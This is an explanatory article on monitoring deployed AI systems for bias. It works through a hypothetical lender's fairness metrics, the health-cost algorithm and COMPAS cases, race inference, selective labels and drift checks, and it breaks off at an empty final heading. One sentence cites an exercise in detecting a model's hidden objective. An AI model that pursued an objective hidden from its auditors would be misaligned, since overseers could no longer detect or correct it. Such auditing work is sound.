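# Monitoring deployed AI systems for bias: automated checks, training data and human correction

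## How biased data produces biased decisions, and what a monitor measures

Bias monitoring means measuring whether a deployed AI system's decisions or mistakes fall unequally on different groups of people. Lenders, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies use AI systems to sort and rank people, and these systems usually learn from records of past cases. If those records reflect unequal treatment of groups, the system tends to repeat it.

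Organisations now commonly test AI systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a controlled setting cannot reproduce the conditions of real use, and that systems do not always perform in the field as they did in the test. The report defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it has gone into use. A program called a monitor can do much of this work. It reads decisions as the system makes them and keeps an estimate of disparity up to date. A disparity is any measured difference between groups, whether or not it is unjust.

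### A lender's model

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. To build its model, it gathers training data on past loans. Each record contains the facts known at the time (income, debts, years in the job) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". A training program searches for the combination of facts that best predicts the label. The model takes a new application and returns a score, which estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone whose score is above it.

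Deployment begins when the system starts to process real applicants. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call these people the use population. They may differ from the development population, on which the model's builders trained and tested it.

In the first month the lender's decisions come out as follows.

| | Applications | Approved | Selection rate |
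|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 840 | 42% |

Dividing group B's selection rate by group A's gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from employment discrimination law, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as now a general convention across fairness research. The lender passes narrowly, since 41 fewer approvals in group B would have put its ratio below 0.8.

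The ratio gives no hint of the cause. Group B's applicants may have lower incomes this month, the training data may be at fault, or a data feed may have broken. (Whether a gap of this size could be chance is a question for significance tests and alarm limits, which come later.)

### Four faults in the data

The simplest problem is having too few cases from a group. If the lender's records hold many thousands of loans to group A and a few hundred to group B, the model's predictions are less reliable for group B because it has fewer examples to learn from. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used in image recognition. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Sampling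 groups in proportion to their share of the population does not always fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of the data, which may still be too few cases.

More data helps with that fault, but not when the labels record past prejudice. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she adds photographs of women. The other has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability, trained on ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it seldom picks women. He adds data on more women, but the model doesn't improve because their ratings have the same bias. The lender would have the second engineer's problem if its labels were former loan officers' judgments of who was creditworthy instead of records of actual repayment.

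Even accurate labels can perpetuate past injustice. Suppose group B defaulted more often because employers had long underpaid its members. The default records would be correct, but they would reflect that unfair treatment. Whether to call this bias depends on a moral assumption. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes explicit that historical bias exists only if the recorded trait ought not to depend on group membership. Someone who takes the data at face value will see the same difference as a legitimate reason for unequal decisions. A monitor can measure the difference, but it cannot determine which view is right.

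A model can also start out sound and go wrong because the population has changed since training. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston thirty years ago will probably not represent the city today. This kind of change, whether in the incoming cases, the outcomes or the model's accuracy, is called drift. It is perhaps the best reason to monitor a system after release, since inspecting the original data alone would not reveal it.

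The remaining fault is using the wrong proxy as the target. The model then predicts something easy to record instead of the thing that matters, and it can predict that proxy very accurately.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a wrong proxy comes from US health care, where health systems use commercial software to pick patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes of one widely used product for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, which means Black patients had to be sicker to get the same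 score.

The bias came from the label the developer had trained the model to predict, which was the next year's medical costs. The developer chose it on the reasonable-sounding view that sick people cost more. The model predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients, so the model underestimated their relative need for care. To explain the lower spending, the researchers point to barriers to access and to Black patients' dealings with the health system itself, including trust and discrimination.

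To measure how much difference this made, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5% of those selected automatically, up from 17.7%. These are percentages of the selected patients, not of all Black patients, and 46.5% describes an ideal correction, not a working model. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data. Changing only the label, from total cost to chronic conditions, nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

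The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Switching to a label that combined health with cost then cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The software never used race as an input. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain that leaving out the protected trait, the remedy most people think of first, fails because other recorded facts predict it. A model can therefore pick up group membership without being given it, and the lender's software may infer race from a postcode.

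### Three measures on one table

To see what a monitor might compute, suppose the lender knew whether every applicant would repay, including those it refused. In reality, it learns this only for the people it approved, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose also that the model gives just two scores, high (a 90% chance of repaying) and low (30%), and that the lender approves the high scorers.

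| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 3,600 | 756 |
| Approved, would default | 400 | 84 |
| Refused, would repay | 1,200 | 348 |
| Refused, would default | 2,800 | 812 |
| All who would repay | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 1,104 of 2,000 (55.2%) |

The percentages in the last row are the base rates, the share of each group with the favourable outcome.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require the lender to approve the same share of each group. The lender approves 50% of one group and 42% of the other, so it fails this test. The measure can be calculated without outcome data. But *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) warns against reading it alone when base rates differ, because equal selection rates can hide unequal error rates, and vice versa. Hardt and colleagues also object that a lender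 could choose carefully in group A and carelessly in group B and still pass, as long as the approval rates matched. They add that a perfect model would fail, since here it would approve 60% of one group and 55.2% of the other.

True-positive rates are equal when people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. That chance is 3,600 out of 4,800, or 75%, in group A and 756 out of 1,104, or 68.5%, in group B. This condition fails too, since people in group B who would repay are more likely to be turned away. Hardt and colleagues call the condition equal opportunity. Their stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false-positive rates, the share approved among those who would default. Those rates are 12.5% in group A and 9.4% in group B.

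Calibration requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. Among high scorers, 3,600 of 4,000 in group A and 756 of 840 in group B would repay, which is 90% in each group. Among low scorers, 30% would repay in each group. The month's decisions therefore satisfy this definition of fairness exactly, but they violate two others.

### Why they cannot all hold

The lender could try to repair the failures by equalising selection rates, which means approving 160 more people from group B, all low scorers, of whom 48 would repay. Group B then has 1,000 approvals and 804 repayments, a repayment rate of 80.4% against 90% in group A. Its true-positive rate rises to 72.8%, still short of 75%. Reaching 75% takes 240 extra approvals, which raises group B's selection rate to 54%, above group A's, and lowers the repayment rate among its approved applicants to 76.7%.

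The score itself stays calibrated, because the lender has changed only the rule for group B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that using a separate threshold for each group can equalize error rates in this way. However, approval then no longer means the same risk in both groups, and two people with the same low score may get different decisions depending on their group.

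A cleverer model would not escape. There are two ways to work out the share of a group that both gets a loan and repays it, and they must agree:

selection rate × repayment rate among the approved = base rate × true-positive rate

The share of group A's applicants who are approved and repay equals the selection rate times the repayment rate among the approved, and also the base rate times the true-positive rate: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. If both groups had the same selection rate, repayment rate among the approved and true-positive rate, they would also have the same base rate, unless the lender approved nobody who repays. Their base rates are 60% and 55.2%, so at least one of the other three rates must differ between the groups.

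Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the matching equation for errors:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR the false-positive rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the repayment rate among approved applicants, and FNR the share of good applicants refused. If both of the lender's groups have a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 25%, their false-positive rates are 12.5% and 10.3%. With PPV and FNR equal across the groups, the false-positive rates cannot also be equal while p differs.

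Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that people rated high-risk went on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova showed that, with that gap, a score that satisfies Northpointe's test must have unequal error rates.

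Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. If a score is calibrated in each group, people with the same outcome can have the same average score across groups only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, generalized this by showing that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of calibration, equal error rates at every threshold and equal selection rates at every threshold.

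Conflicts between fairness measures matter more in practice when the groups' base rates are further apart. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying conflicting measures at once, provided the testers tolerated a small disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that a model can nearly meet all their fairness conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. A lender whose groups' base rates differ by five percentage points therefore has more room for compromise than one whose groups differ by thirty.

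Someone therefore has to choose a measure, preferably before the figures come in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice on the harm. For a screening test that triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most. For detention, it may be the number of people held who would not have offended, and for a clinical score that a physician reads, it may be calibration. For a loan, an equal true-positive rate seems the best choice, because the person wronged is the one who would have repaid. However, selective labels make that measure the hardest to compute, so only selection rates are available on the first day.

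A model that passes its bias checks may still be biased. Smola and Smola prove that a model can meet every item on any finite checklist while the groups still differ on some further criterion. A faulty label is a more common problem, and it distorts any measure that relies on outcomes. The health-care algorithm, for example, was well calibrated against cost, which was the faulty label. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked against data from audit studies.

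### Bias, malfunction and the monitoring cycle

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the health-care model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". In a malfunction, by contrast, the aim may be fine, but the system does not do what its designers intended. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, coding errors at the credit bureau Equifax led the company to miscalculate credit scores for several hundred thousand consumers and send the wrong scores to lenders. In its consent order, the CFPB (2025) treated the errors as a failure of accuracy procedures and an unfair practice.

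A broken data feed and bias learned from training data can look identical in a monitor's figures. Suppose a lender's supplier of income data started sending blanks for several employers where many members of group B work, and the lender's model read each blank as zero. Group B's selection rate would fall, just as it would if the model had learned a bias against the group. Timing is a clue, because a broken feed tends to cause a sudden drop, whereas bias from the training data is present from the first month. A better test is to restore the correct inputs and rerun the same applications. If the gap closes, the feed caused it; if it remains, the lender has to examine the labels, the target and the make-up of the training data.

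Monitoring runs as a cycle. The lender records each decision with its inputs, its score and, later, its outcome, along with whatever it may lawfully know about group membership. It checks the incoming data and the training data for missing groups, broken fields and drift. It compares the chosen measures with limits set in advance, and a value beyond its limit raises an alarm. People review the alarm and the cases behind it, and the lender corrects any fault they find, which may be in a data feed, a threshold or the label itself. The lender then retrains the model on newer cases, which its own past decisions have shaped (a feedback loop), and starts recording again. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found that validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring are still at an early stage.

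## Recording decisions, group membership and outcomes

The lender's monitor needs three facts about each application: what the system and the staff decided, which group the applicant belongs to, and whether the applicant repays. The lender can record the decision as it happens. It is often not allowed to ask about group membership. It learns about repayment months or years later, and only for the people it approved.

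### One entry in a decision log

Suppose a woman applied in March 2024 and the data feed left her income blank, which the model read as zero. A complete log entry would look like this.

| Field | Example | What the lender cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2024, 10:42 | Tell a sudden drop from a gap that was always there |
| Model version | 4.2 | Separate a change in the model from a change in the applicants |
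| Inputs | Income 0, debts $9,000, six years in the job | Rerun the application, or spot the broken feed |
| Score | 0.58 | Check calibration |
| Threshold | 0.60 | Tell lower scores from a stricter policy |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Measure the system's own selection rates |
| Final human decision | Approve | Count overrides, or measure the selection rates that applicants really faced |
| Later outcome | Repaid, March 2026 | Calculate any error rate |

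The lender has to store the inputs exactly as the model received them. If an applicant's income is later corrected and the lender keeps only the new figure, nobody can work out why the score was low. Recording the model version matters most when a vendor can update the model without notice. Each entry also needs an application number to link it to the repayment record, which is usually kept in another system.

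*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used a log of about 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had scored for employers. Each row held the submission time, the position, a model ID and the score. The vendor had kept the applicants' inputs, and its models always gave the same score for the same inputs, so the researchers could calculate how every model would have scored each applicant. Before their analysis, they removed test models, unscored applications and duplicates, and corrected errors that had given several employers the same ID. They counted any score above 0.5 as "recommend", although some employers saw three or five grades instead of two.

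Many organisations don't keep everything in one log. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues described one barrier to monitoring as logging across distributed infrastructure, where separate parts of a system each keep their own records. For the lender, the score might sit with a software vendor, the override in the loan officers' program and the repayment in the accounts department. The lender cannot match these records without a shared application number.

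Companies also withhold information from one another. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that much of what a monitor needs is proprietary, and that firms have little incentive to report incidents. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they report back, and activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent. The report also cites an exercise in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The NIST report compiles accounts from practitioners and papers, mostly about generative AI, and does not measure how common each problem is. Monitoring is probably easier for a lender with one scoring model than for most of the workshop participants.

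### Asking applicants, or a sample of them

The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask, but US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race or ethnicity except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). There is also an exception for voluntary answers that a lender uses only to check its compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*).

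Even when organisations ask people for their race or ethnicity, many don't answer. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn's team tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of bias right, but could not reliably estimate its size.

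A random sample avoids self-selection if the people sampled reply. If the lender surveyed 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants and all of them answered, about 200 would belong to group B. The measured gap in selection rates, 8 percentage points, would then have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Surveying 4,000 would halve the margin. If half of the people surveyed didn't reply, the lender would again have to guess how they differ from those who did.

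### Inferring group membership from name and address

US regulators and researchers often estimate race from a person's surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on how common a surname is in each group with figures on who lives in each area. For two groups, Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | surname, area) = P(surname | B) × P(B | area) / [P(surname | B) × P(B | area) + P(surname | A) × P(A | area)]

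In a hypothetical area of 10,000 people, 20% belong to group B and the rest to group A. If 6 in 1,000 members of group B and 1 in 1,000 members of group A have a particular surname, the area should have 12 people with that name in group B (2,000 × 0.006) and 8 in group A (8,000 × 0.001). A resident with the name therefore has a 12 in 20, or 60%, chance of belonging to group B. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) estimates that a person with the surname Diaz in postcode 90403 has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white.

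The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group, which isn't quite true because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The census figures also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names.

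Even correct probabilities can give the wrong gap, depending on how the monitor uses them. It can assign each person to the most likely group, or count the person above as 0.6 of a member of group B and 0.4 of a member of group A. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, and the monitor has only addresses. In the table's second row, the lender also refuses half of group B in the rich neighbourhood.

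| | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours treated alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Half of group B refused in the rich area | 55 points | 85 points | 34 points |

Assigning people to their most likely group inflates the gap because it counts everyone in the rich area as group A and everyone in the poor area as group B. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap when neighbours are treated equally. When they aren't, it spreads refusals across both groups in proportion to the area's population, which hides part of the discrimination.

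Both errors appeared when Chen and colleagues tested the two methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications, inferring race from location alone although applicants had reported it. Hard assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants by an amount that depended on the cutoff, while weighting understated them. These errors matter for enforcement because BISG was used to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics argued that the method exaggerates disparities.

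Weighting can miss more than half of a gap. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) used North Carolina's voter file, where the true difference between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1. Their correction raised it to 48.5, but it assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. That assumption fails if a decision-maker discriminates by name.

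Inferred race can overstate the gap for one group and understate it for another in the same dataset. Xin and colleagues compared reported with inferred race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using a version of BISG that adds first names. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white. The researchers then gave each voter the average car-insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. When they used inferred instead of reported race, the Black–white gap in monthly premiums rose by 29%, from 2.66 to 3.42, while the Asian–white gap fell from 2.04 to 1.77. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the Black–white gap to 1.71, but both the errors and the premiums varied with neighbourhood. The inflation may therefore be smaller for decisions that depend less on address.

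A lender that monitors its own model has the advantage of knowing which facts the model uses. If the lender infers race from all of those facts, weighting gives an unbiased estimate of gaps in the model's decisions, as Chen and colleagues and McCartan and colleagues both show. But the lender would need to know how income, debts and the other facts vary with race, and census tables of names and addresses don't contain that information.

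### Matching records without revealing them

Encryption allows one party to hold the group data and another to hold the decisions. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for hiring. After the hiring process ends, a candidate tells a trusted third party her group, which it codes as a number, such as 1. The third party then draws a random number, such as 37, and makes two shares, 1 + 37 = 38 and 1 − 37 = −36. The employer stores one share and the third party stores the other. Neither share reveals the group on its own, but their average is 1. The employer and the third party can jointly calculate each group's selection rate from the protected shares without the employer learning anyone's group. The candidate still has to trust the third party, which sees her answer before splitting it.

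This method still depends on people volunteering the information. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about doing so. Respondents ranked the type of data and the privacy protection high among the features of such a scheme, but the fairness goal and the payment mattered more when they chose between complete scenarios. They also trusted research centres more than companies. The schemes were hypothetical, so the real response rate could be quite different. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds that the organisation running the system cannot check or debug group data that it never sees.

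LinkedIn runs an encrypted system within the company, with the data split between two teams. The fairness team holds BISG probabilities, supplemented by the few self-reports, and a product team holds scores and outcomes. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, and the order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the teams can match records without reading the identities. The fairness team adds up the encrypted outcomes, weighted by group probability, and the product team decrypts only the totals. Osoba and colleagues report no statistically significant disparity in either of the two ranking systems they measured. In one, however, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the figure for the full test data, probably because the measurement covered only part of the country. Encryption does not correct for an unrepresentative sample or for errors in BISG.

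The privacy objection is that group data is dangerous to hold at all. Someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous totals or use the data to discriminate, and Osoba and colleagues accept that such harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. They reply that bias would go undetected without any measurement, and that a company can limit the danger by never assigning anyone a single race and by deleting individual data after each run. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) similarly distinguishes, as its title indicates, between labelling a person and measuring a population. Osoba and colleagues' reply seems right for measuring totals, but when the totals show a gap, these safeguards prevent reviewers from pulling out the affected group's cases to see what went wrong.

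### Outcomes that arrive late

The lender should compare loans of the same age. A borrower who will default in month 20 looks like a good borrower in month 5, so this year's loans would show fewer defaults than those from three years ago simply because borrowers had had less time to default.

The lender can wait for loans to finish, but by then it may have used a faulty model for years. *Hidden Tails* (2026) takes this approach by excluding unfinished loans from its data. The lender can also use an early sign of trouble, such as default within five months, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) does. This gives an answer sooner but misses everyone who defaults later.

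### Outcomes that never arrive

Because of selective labels, the lender never sees a repayment record for the people it refused. Courts have the same problem with bail, since a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing the defendant. *Hidden Tails* analyses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, in which 53,367 loans have a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications, 86% of the total, have none.

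Error rates for approved borrowers alone can therefore be misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the true-positive rate among approved borrowers is 100% in every group, so the gap is always zero. The lender's records show only that 90% of approved borrowers in each group repaid. They don't identify the 1,548 good applicants it refused, so the lender can't calculate its actual true-positive rates of 75% and 68.5% from them. In a simulation based on consumer-loan data, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* likewise found that testing models only on funded applicants understated the models' disparities.

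The lender refused 4,000 people in group A and 1,160 in group B. It doesn't know their outcomes, but it can at least work out what different possible outcomes would imply.

| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | True-positive rate, group A | True-positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| 30% (the true figure) | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| 40% | 69.2% | 62.0% |
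| All | 47.4% | 39.5% |

The lender can calculate these bounds at no cost, but they are too wide to use without further assumptions. If all the refused applicants in one group would have repaid and all those in the other would have defaulted, the gap could be 61 points against group B or 53 points in its favour, depending on which group would have repaid. If the lender assumes that refused applicants in both groups would repay at the same rate, somewhere between 20% and 40%, the range narrows to between 5 and 7 points against group B, but nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption.

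Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, a practice called reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on how many people the lender refused in each group and how wrong the predictions are for them. If the lender's predictions were right for group A (30%) but too low for group B (20%), the rates would come out at 75% and 76.5%, making group B seem to have the advantage. The lender cannot check such predictions against its own records. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses a German bank's 9,780 applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000, and concludes that the data cannot identify the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. The inputs for approved and rejected applicants may also differ. In the LendingClub files, the credit department may have reduced the loan amount recorded for an approved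 borrower, while the amount for a rejected applicant is the full request.

The lender can get real outcomes for people it would otherwise refuse by approving a small random share of them. At 2%, it would make about 103 extra loans a month, 23 of them in group B, and about 72 of the 103 would default. After a year it would have some 280 such loans in group B, enough to estimate that group's true-positive rate at roughly 65% to 73%. The lender would lose money on the defaults, which would also damage the borrowers' credit. Insurers face a milder version of this problem when they choose which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes picking claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk.

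Differences between lenient and strict reviewers can provide similar evidence without extra loans. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random. A strict officer approves 50 in every 100, of whom 45 repay, and a lenient one approves 60, of whom 48 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would and ten more, three of those ten repay, which suggests a 30% repayment rate among people just below the strict officer's cutoff. The comparison is unreliable if the lenient officer handles easier cases or ranks applicants differently. Officers may also respond to things that nobody records, such as an applicant's manner, and in that case *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for accuracy and fairness. The method can't estimate repayment among people whom even the most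 lenient officer refuses, and it can't be used when a lender automates every decision with one threshold, because there are no officers to compare.

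## Checking training data and tracing a disparity back to it

Suppose the lender retrains its model every three months on its newest records. Before each retraining, a program checks the data for broken fields and for differences between groups. Many of the same checks can also run on each day's applications. If a disparity still appears in the decisions, the lender has to trace it back to the data that produced it.

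### Checks for broken data

A validity check compares a field with a rule. The lender might require income to be a number, to lie between zero and $10 million and to be present in at least 99% of applications. A model can have dozens of inputs, so monitoring tools use the training data as a guide to what is normal. Model Monitor, a tool from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), calculates each field's mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and number of distinct values. It then checks live data for wrong types, missing entries and out-of-range values, as AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* explains.

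These checks work better when a lender runs them separately for each source of applications. Barking Iguana's *Keeping Watch on Bias After Launch*, a tutorial, describes a hypothetical lender that starts taking applications from brokers. The lender's software can't read the brokers' format, so it leaves verified income blank, mostly for self-employed applicants. Their approval rate falls from 54% to 38%, but they make up only 7% of applicants, so the overall rate falls by about one point and nobody notices. Counting the blank fields would have revealed the fault in the first week.

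Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the inputs. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on a European Commission site, cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which a dedicated drift detector caught a change in the data, caused by COVID-19, that overall accuracy did not reveal. Lenders have a further reason to monitor inputs, because they learn their models' accuracy only months or years later.

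### Measuring bias before training

AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight measures that need only the data, so the lender can calculate them before it trains a model. The table shows four of them for the lender's month of data. The label is "approved", which the lender would use if its model learned from past decisions. Group A is the favoured group (a) and group B is the disfavoured one (d).

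| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance (CI) | (nₐ − n_d) / (nₐ + n_d), where n is the number of people | (8,000 − 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.6 |
| Difference in proportions of labels (DPL) | qₐ − q_d, where q is the share with the favourable label | 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares for each label | (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08 |
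| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Σ Pₐ(y) × ln[Pₐ(y) / P_d(y)], where P(y) is the share with label y | 0.013 |

Class imbalance runs from −1 to 1, and AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)* warns that values near either end carry a substantial risk of biased predictions. But the measure doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A lender with 80 records from group A and 20 from group B would also have a class imbalance of 0.6, and 20 records are too few for a model to learn from. The lender should therefore also check the number of records in each group.

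AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* explains that a model trained on data with a large label gap is likely to reproduce it, although a large gap isn't always a problem. The distance measures are useful when there are more than two outcomes. With yes-or-no labels, total variation distance equals the size of the label gap and adds no information. Suppose 70% of group A's borrowers repay on time, 20% repay late and 10% default, while the figures for group B are 60%, 30% and 10%. In both groups 90% repay, so the label gap is zero, but the total variation distance is 0.1.

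A gap may also disappear once the lender compares similar applicants. Group B accounts for 22.5% of the month's refusals and 17.4% of its approvals, a difference of 5.1 points. Conditional demographic disparity is the average of this difference across subgroups, such as people asking for loans of similar size. If the average is close to zero, loan size accounts for the difference, though it may not be a fair reason to refuse someone.

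These results change when the label is "repaid", because the lender has that label only for borrowers it approved. Class imbalance rises to 0.65 among approved borrowers, since the lender refuses a larger share of group B. The label gap falls to zero because 90% of approved borrowers in each group repaid, although the true gap among all applicants is 4.8 points. Careful selection in both groups can therefore produce a label gap near zero even if repayment rates differ among all applicants.

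To find proxies for group membership, the lender can train a second model to guess each applicant's group from the other fields. The lender then gives this model pairs of applicants, one from each group, and counts how often it correctly picks the member of group B. A result of 50% is no better than guessing, while 90% means the other fields together are a strong proxy for group. The test is circular if the lender inferred group membership from surnames and addresses, because postcode will then predict labels that were partly derived from it.

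Checking which inputs the lending model relies on is a weaker test. Importance scores, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, may show postcode as influential and group membership as irrelevant. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls this "correlation laundering", in which the scores credit the proxy with importance that belongs to the protected trait, so the discrimination looks neutral.

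### Comparing live data with a baseline

AWS's Clarify calculates the bias measures above, and its Model Monitor runs checks on a schedule. AWS closed both to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change* and *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, though existing customers can keep using them. AWS now advises users to calculate the bias measures themselves, since they are simple arithmetic, and to look for drift with Evidently, an open-source tool. Evidently is still maintained; PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, has version 0.7.23, signed on 11 September 2026.

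Evidently compares a reference dataset, usually the training data, with a current one, such as last week's applications. Evidently AI's documentation gives the default rules. If the reference has 1,000 rows or fewer, Evidently runs a significance test on each field and reports drift when the p-value is 0.05 or less. For larger datasets it calculates a distance between the old and new values and reports drift at 0.1 or more. One of the available distances is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bands and compares the share of people in each:

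PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Suppose 0.1% of applicants in each group had an income of zero in the reference data. A feed then breaks, and zeros appear for 1% of group A and 6% of group B. The share across all applicants is now 2%. With zero as one band and all other incomes as another, the PSI is 0.06, which is below the limit. The PSI for group B alone is 0.25. The lender would detect the fault only by running the test separately for each group.

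If the feed sent blanks instead of zeros, the drift test would miss the fault even in group B. By default, Evidently's drift tests don't respond to a rise in blanks, because the tool removes empty values before it compares two datasets. Its documentation recommends a separate test for empty values.

An alert rule based on the share of fields that have drifted can also miss a fault in a single field. AWS's suggested setup for batches of predictions sends an alert by default when more than 30% of fields have drifted, and a lighter setup uses 5%. If the lender's model has 20 inputs and only income breaks, exactly 5% of the fields have drifted, which doesn't exceed either limit. The lighter setup lets users name critical fields, any one of which triggers an alert if it drifts, and income should be one of them.

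Clarify instead checks the gap between groups' selection rates in live decisions against a range the user sets. In the example in AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, the range is −0.1 to 0.1 and the check runs every two days. Because two days' decisions may be a small sample, Clarify calculates a confidence interval around the gap and sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range. The lender receives about 670 applications in two days, 130 of them from group B. At 95% confidence, it would get no alert until the gap reached about 19 points, with group B's selection rate down to 31%. Using a month of decisions for each check would detect much smaller gaps.

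### A feedback loop over three retrainings

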